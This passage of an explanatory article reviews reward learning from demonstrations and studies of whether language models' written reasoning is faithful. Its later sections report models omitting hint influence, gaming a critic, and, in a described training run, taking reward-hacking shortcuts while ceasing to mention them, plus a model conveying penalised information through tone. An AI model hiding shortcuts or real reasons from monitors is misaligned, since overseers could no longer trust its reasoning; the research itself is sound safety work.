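| Source of demonstrations | People, for GSM8K | GPT-5, reference answers, human poets | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

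### RARO: learning from answers alone

People publish far more finished work than thinking. Cai and colleagues give highly rated answers on question-and-answer websites as an example. Plain cloning can train a model to produce such answers, but not to reason its way to them. The probability of an answer a to a question q is a sum over every reasoning trace z that could lead to it:

π(a | q) = Σ π(a, z | q)

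No computer can add up that many terms. RARO instead learns a reward for answers and uses reinforcement learning to find the reasoning. It updates the reward by the same rule as maximum-entropy IRL, raising it for the demonstrator's answers and lowering it for the model's.

In the simplest design, a critic sees one answer and judges whether the demonstrator or the model wrote it. Cai and colleagues found this unstable, because as the model improves, the critic can do little but guess, and guesses make a poor reward. RARO's critic instead sees both answers to the same question, reasons in writing, and either picks the answer it thinks is the demonstrator's or declares a tie. The critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and, in the mathematical tasks, 0.55 for a tie, so picking has the higher expected reward only when the critic is more than 55% sure. The model receives 1 when the critic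 mistakes its answer for the demonstrator's and 0.6 for a tie. After about 150 training steps in one run, the critic was declaring ties about 70% of the time.

One language model both writes the answers and acts as the critic. Half of the critic's training examples come from a store of old answers, because otherwise the model learns to cycle through tricks that the critic can no longer detect. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems, removing this store lowered accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, which is about the accuracy that fine-tuning achieved. Removing the critic's option to declare a tie instead lowered accuracy to 38.6%.

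| Task and model size | Untrained | Fine-tuned on answers | RARO | Reward for checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to a human poet's, 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | n/a |

Scores for the untrained models are available here, and they confirm the suspicion about fine-tuning, which made the 7-billion-parameter model slightly worse at mathematics. But fine-tuning on bare answers is a weak baseline, because it trains a model to answer without reasoning first. A fairer baseline rewards the model for reasoning that makes the demonstrator's answer more probable. With the largest model, it reached 49.3% on DeepMath, 8.2 points below RARO.

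The Countdown model had to make 24 from four numbers, and it learned to search without being shown how. Given 19, 11, 48 and 6, it tried (48 − 11) × (19 − 6), noted that 481 was too high, and tried other combinations. On its twentieth attempt it found 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)) = 24. Raising its output limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy from 54.4% to 61.3%, while the fine-tuned model gained nothing from a higher limit. Gandhi and colleagues had to write out failed searches for their model to copy, but RARO doesn't need worked solutions to include failed attempts because the model generates them itself during training.

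This also means that RARO learns nothing about how the demonstrator thought. Its reward depends only on the answer, which makes it a form of outcome supervision with a learned judge. In mathematics, when the two answers agree, the judge can declare a tie without being able to solve the problem, so the demonstrator's answer largely serves as an answer key.

Poetry is a better test of RARO's intended use, because no program can check a poem. The demonstrations were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, with prompts that GPT-5 wrote to fit them. GPT-5 was also the only judge of the results, so the 25% reflects one language model's preferences. Training was less stable than in mathematics, and rewards fluctuated. The method may also limit how good the poems can get, because the critic is rewarded for identifying the human poem. If the model's poems became recognisably better than the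 poets', a well-trained critic would learn to pick the worse poem of each pair, and training would push the model back towards the poets' level.

### rePIRL: rewards from complete solutions

Wu and colleagues adapt maximum-entropy IRL, which has to add up contributions from every possible path. Ziebart and colleagues could do that for a road map, but no computer can do it for every possible text. rePIRL makes an estimate from the policy's own attempts instead. An attempt τ with total reward r(τ) gets the weight

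w = exp(r(τ)) / π(τ)

Suppose two solutions have the same reward, but the policy writes the first four times as often as the second. Each copy of the first then gets a quarter of the weight of a copy of the second, so the difference in frequency doesn't distort the estimate. The program uses these weights to raise the reward of the demonstrator's solutions and lower the reward of the policy's.

The paper describes its method as needing the fewest assumptions of its kind, since it doesn't require step labels or access to the demonstrator's probabilities. But the full algorithm requires a way to check answers, because it adds attempts that reach the right answer to the demonstrator's solutions as good examples and counts only failed attempts as bad. The policy's reward also combines the learned reward with an ordinary one for correct answers, which has 10 to 20 times the weight.

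For the main experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 mathematics problems and 7,000 programming problems. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and two programming tests, with answers generated by choosing the most probable token at each point.

| Training | Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Programming, Qwen3-4B |
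|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 22.5% | 30.5% | 34.0% |
| Cloning Claude's solutions | 20.6% | 21.4% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.7% | 24.1% | 38.4% | 35.5% |
| Cloning, then reward for correct answers | 25.7% | 21.6% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| rePIRL | 33.5% | 27.7% | 41.6% | 39.8% |

Cloning the solutions lowered all four averages and spoiled the reinforcement learning that followed, but using them as examples for a critic helped somewhat. This is the clearest evidence in the three studies for inferring a reward instead of copying, although the gain over a simple reward for correct answers is small. The smaller model's gain in mathematics is 1.8 points, mostly from AIME 2024, where rePIRL solved three of the 30 problems and the simpler method solved one. When Wu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, which gives a steadier estimate, that gain shrank to 0.7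 points, and the larger model's gain in mathematics shrank from 3.2 to 1.2.

The answer check matters here too. When the researchers stopped counting the policy's correct attempts as good examples, the smaller model's average mathematics score fell to 31.7%, the same as with no learned reward.

Still, the learned reward seems to contain more than a record of which answers were right. Wu and colleagues trained only on problems that the larger model had failed to solve. The learned reward produced improvement early on and reached a higher accuracy than a reward for correct answers, which achieved little for a long time. In another test, they kept the critic fixed and used it to train a new model on different problems, without checking any answers. This worked about as well as training with an answer key, though they had to penalize badly formatted answers to keep the model from gaming the critic.

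### Using people as the demonstrators

Wu and colleagues note that their method could learn from people, because it needs only recordings and not the demonstrator's probabilities, but they tested it only with solutions from language models. RARO's only human source was poetry, which came without any reasoning. Of the three methods, only R-AIRL was tested on reasoning that people wrote, and its GSM8K data consists of tidy solutions to school problems that leave out the dead ends.

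Encouragingly, R-AIRL's largest gains over fine-tuning, about 14 to 16 points for each model, came on GSM8K, the only set of questions whose solutions are known to be written by people. This is what we would expect if human wording is the obstacle, because a policy that learns from a reward can keep its own wording.

Extending this to the problems that motivated process supervision will be harder. R-AIRL and rePIRL both rely on matching final answers to keep the critic from rewarding style, and a 20-year hospital plan has no final answer to match. Corrupted examples might replace the answer check, but someone would have to know how to make a good plan subtly bad, which is much harder than changing a plus to a minus in a math solution.

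## Whether the written steps are what produces the answer

Copying people's steps and rewarding a model's own steps both train on text, in the hope that a model that writes good steps also uses them to solve problems. But a network does a lot of computation that doesn't appear in the text, so it may reach its answer in another way.

### Faithful, correct, readable, human-like

Reasoning is faithful if the written trace reflects the computation that led to the model's answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use much the same definition. ("Chain of thought" is the usual name for a language model's reasoning trace.) A trace can also be correct, readable or human-like, and these properties don't guarantee one another. Here are four ways a model might handle the cookie problem, whose answer is 96 ÷ 16 = 6:

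| What the model does | Faithful | Correct | Readable | Human-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers the answer, then writes out textbook working it didn't use | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Works out 8 × 12 as 86, writes that down and divides it by 16 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Works in private abbreviations, each leading to the next | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Multiplies 16 by 1, by 1.01, by 1.02 and so on until it gets 96, listing every attempt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

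A reader can judge the last three columns from the text, but not the first column. The first model's trace gives the least information about where the answer came from, even though it looks the best of the four.

### Why copying steps isn't enough

Suppose two networks learn by supervised fine-tuning from a solution that ends with "96 ÷ 16 = 6". One gets the 6 by dividing the two numbers in that line, and the other recalls it from the question. If both give the 6 the same probability, their loss on it is the same, so training doesn't favor the first. The recorded steps may also differ from the reasoning the person actually used, since people often reconstruct their reasoning afterwards. Thought Cloning's agents mostly acted in line with the thoughts they generated, but their training data came from a program that wrote down the plans it was actually following.

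In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems, and gave some of the models traces from unrelated problems. These models learned to write traces about the wrong problem, yet they correctly answered 82% of new problems that were no longer than those in training. A model trained to answer without a trace scored 88%, so there was no sign that the unrelated traces helped.

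Most of that success came from short problems. On problems needing 15 operations, the models with borrowed traces got only 20% right, compared with 99% for a model trained on proper traces. Written steps can therefore be very useful, but a model doesn't necessarily use what it writes before its answer.

### Interfering with the trace

Researchers can't simply read off the computation inside a large network, so they change something and see what happens to the answer.

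The simplest test is to cut the trace short. If a model answers 6 to the cookie problem before writing any steps, it didn't need them. Zaman and Srivastava use a version of this test that replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to it in some way.

A researcher can also insert an error, such as changing the 96 to 86, and let the model continue. An answer of 5.375 shows that the model used the altered line. An answer of 6 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the line or corrected it without comment. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues that cut traces short and planted mistakes in them. The answers depended on the trace much more for some tasks than for others.

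In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025) inserted a correct solution into the reasoning of three models partway through problems from AIME 2024, worded as though the model had written it. The models often went on to question the solution, and sometimes discarded it and gave a wrong answer. In one case a model accepted the right answer nearly 3,000 tokens later, writing that it was short of time. The test was small, and a model trained to question its own steps may be right to question an unfamiliar one. Still, a step can appear in the trace without determining the answer.

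### Giving a hint

The most common test is to add a hint to the question and check whether the trace mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* One question was which culture was known as the temple-mound builders. Without a hint, the model correctly chose "Mississippian". When they added that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switched to that answer.

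They looked only at cases where the model switched to the hinted answer. A second language model then judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Repeating the hint's words didn't count as acknowledgment. One trace passed because it included the conclusion that the model should respect the professor's choice. Another failed because it simply asserted that the Hohokam built temple mounds.

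| Hint | QwQ-32B-Preview | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best non-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| A black square beside one option, as beside the right answers in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| An answer planted in the model's own earlier reply | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

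Reasoning models did much better on this test than DeepSeek's comparable non-reasoning model, which acknowledged the professor only 7% of the time. But they were still far from reliable. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and the model changed its answer, almost no trace from any model gave the question as the reason.

Chua and Evans suspect the difference comes from training. DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from rewards for correct final answers, which don't depend on how its reasoning reads. Developers of older models typically used reward models that scored the whole response. The researchers didn't have those reward models, so they used GPT-4o to score pairs of responses, and its scores strongly favored the ones that left the hint out. In their example, GPT-4o gave 0 to the trace that acknowledged following the professor and 9 to the one with an invented fact about the Hohokam. This evidence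 is indirect, but it suggests that rewarding convincing explanations can teach a model to leave out its real reasons.

Young ran a larger version of the test in 2026, on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The share of traces that acknowledged an influential hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their final answers to users.

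These percentages are approximate. Young had previously found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

### Right answers from invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues' main experiment uses problems from iGSM, a program that generates school-style arithmetic and records which quantities each step should use. The experiment therefore doesn't rely on a judge's opinion. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as a marsh has manatees. The task is to find how many organs there are in a salt marsh.

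The correct trace goes like this:

1. A manatee has 18 ilea.
2. A marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees.
3. A manatee has 21 salivary glands.
4. A manatee has 21 + 18 = 16 organs. (All results are remainders after division by 23, so 39 becomes 16.)
5. A marsh has 21 × 16 = 14 organs.

A program checks that every step uses the right quantities and gets the arithmetic right, and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. Suppose a model adds the 18 ilea to the 21 manatees instead of the 21 glands in step 4. The answer is still 14, but the trace is invalid because manatees aren't organs.

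The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations, then tested it on longer ones, with 4,096 problems at each length:

| Operations needed | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, just over half of these invalid traces had no formatting or arithmetic errors, so a reader would notice something wrong only by comparing them with the problem.

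The 31.6% figure may not apply to other models or to ordinary arithmetic. With only 23 possible results, a wrong step has a fair chance of leading to the right answer, and a program that always answered zero would score about 15%. Puduppully and colleagues point out that they measured whether traces were valid, not whether they were faithful. An invalid trace could be an accurate record of a lucky mistake. But the increase with length is a reason for caution, because a monitor that works well on familiar problems may be much less reliable on hard ones. This training also gave the model no reason to hide anything.

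In the same study, traces helped the model even when they were unreadable. The researchers scrambled the tokens in the opening sentences of the training traces and left the later sentences intact. With about a fifth of the tokens scrambled, the model never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 60% of the 23-operation problems, slightly more than the model trained on clean traces. With 29% scrambled, it still answered 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as a model with no trace.

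An apparent sign of planning can be a habit copied from the training data. The model trained on clean traces almost never calculated a quantity it didn't need. Earlier researchers had taken this as evidence of planning, but the training traces contained no unnecessary calculations either. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces that calculated every quantity in the problem, only 40% of its traces for 15-operation problems left out all the unnecessary quantities, compared with 99.9% for the model trained on clean traces.

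### Answers that settle early

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of nine models with public weights as they worked through seven sets of reasoning problems. At the end of each written step, they used the logit lens, which converts a network's internal state into probabilities for the next token, as if the model had to answer at that point. They counted the answer as settled if the correct one had a probability above 0.3, and compared this with whether the written steps had stated the answer yet.

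Suppose a trace has ten steps, the internal signal settles at step 2, and the answer first appears in writing at step 9. The two agree at steps 1, 9 and 10, so the alignment is 30%. Alignment averaged 61.9% across all the models and problem sets. Li and colleagues recorded 168,302 mismatches, and in 58.0% of them the signal had already settled but the model kept writing what looked like deliberation.

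A mismatch alone doesn't make a trace misleading, since a person who sees the answer early may sensibly work through the remaining steps to check it. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the late steps affected accuracy. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a late step gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random one. Much of the late text evidently wasn't needed for the answer, whether or not it resembled checking.

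The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where a model settles early on a wrong one. On a question with two options, a probability of 0.3 could also be little more than a guess, though thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 gave similar results. Alignment depended heavily on the task. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91% on a set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B reached only 4% on ProsQA, a planning test. Also on ProsQA, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered 98.3% of questions correctly with an alignment of 33%.

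### Long traces and hard problems

People often take a long trace as a sign that a model is working hard. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with A*, a search method that finds a shortest route through a maze by exploring the most promising squares first. Each search operation adds a line to the trace, so the length of A*'s own trace measures how much work the maze requires.

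Researchers trained a language model from scratch on the traces and solutions of 500,000 mazes, each 30 squares by 30. It solved 80% of new mazes from the same generator, and the lengths of its traces roughly matched those of A*. But it solved only five of 100 grids with no walls, where the agent just has to walk to the goal. On some of the easiest grids, it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a valid route. On mazes from a generator that built quite different layouts, the length of its traces had no visible relation to the difficulty.

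The procedure-cloning network had learned a search rule that worked in every new maze, whereas Palod and colleagues' model seems to have learned what A* traces look like for one kind of maze. Its traces may well have helped it find the route in familiar mazes, but a model can produce a long trace because a problem is unfamiliar as easily as because it is hard.

### Training on what the model writes

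Nobody trained the models in the arithmetic and maze experiments to hide anything. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training acted directly on the model's written reasoning. Google's researchers looked at reward hacks, shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly.

During training, language about shortcuts in the traces became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone reading only the traces might have wrongly concluded that the model was improving. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from view, language about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the drop. This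 was one small run, separate from any production model, and by the end the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts.

Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning can lead it to take a shortcut without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.5, a shortcut earns 1, and writing about the shortcut carries a penalty of 0.8. A shortcut the model writes about then earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt, while one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Something similar happened in Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, where a penalty for mentioning nationality led the model to convey it through tone.

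Rewarding steps that look like good reasoning carries the same risk as training a model to suppress unwanted steps. If a reward model gives high scores to the phrase "let me check that", a model can earn the reward by writing the phrase, whether or not it checks anything. Rewarding steps is safer when the answer depends on them, because improving the steps then improves the solution. Otherwise, the reward may improve only the text.

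### When an incomplete trace is still informative

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test is too harsh. A network's computation is spread over many parts, so a short written account of it has to leave something out. A trace that doesn't mention the professor may be incomplete without being unfaithful. For example, the trace with the invented fact about the Hohokam doesn't show where the idea came from, but the invented fact may still help lead the model to its answer.

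They tested this on three small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. By the hint test, at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful. Yet when they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. They also separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the trace, and found that part of its influence passed through traces that never mentioned the hint.

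Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 16 traces per question from Gemma 3 4B, and the chance that at least one acknowledged the professor was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the single traces were merely incomplete. But if each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 traces would give 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%, and someone who read only one would still usually see no mention of it. Extra samples made little difference for the black squares or for hints hidden in formatting code.

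A stronger reason to read traces is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that work at Google DeepMind found written reasoning to be more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. On iGSM problems with 23 operations, the model with no trace scored 18%, barely better than always answering zero, while the model with clean traces scored 58%. The second model's written steps must have helped it considerably.

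Li and colleagues' results seem to point the other way. Across 35 combinations of model and task, alignment tended to be lower where written reasoning improved accuracy more. However, that pattern depends largely on ProsQA, and their measure tracks when the answer settled, not whether the earlier steps helped to produce it. Those steps may have mattered even if the many pages after them didn't.

A model may need its trace to reach an answer even if some lines are invalid or unreadable, as the invalid and scrambled iGSM traces showed. A model can follow a professor's hint without writing out any steps, so the hint may leave no sign in the text. But it would find a plan with twenty interdependent steps much harder to carry out without writing some of it down. Traces are therefore probably better for catching long plans than small biases, unless training has taught the model to keep its plans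 out of them.
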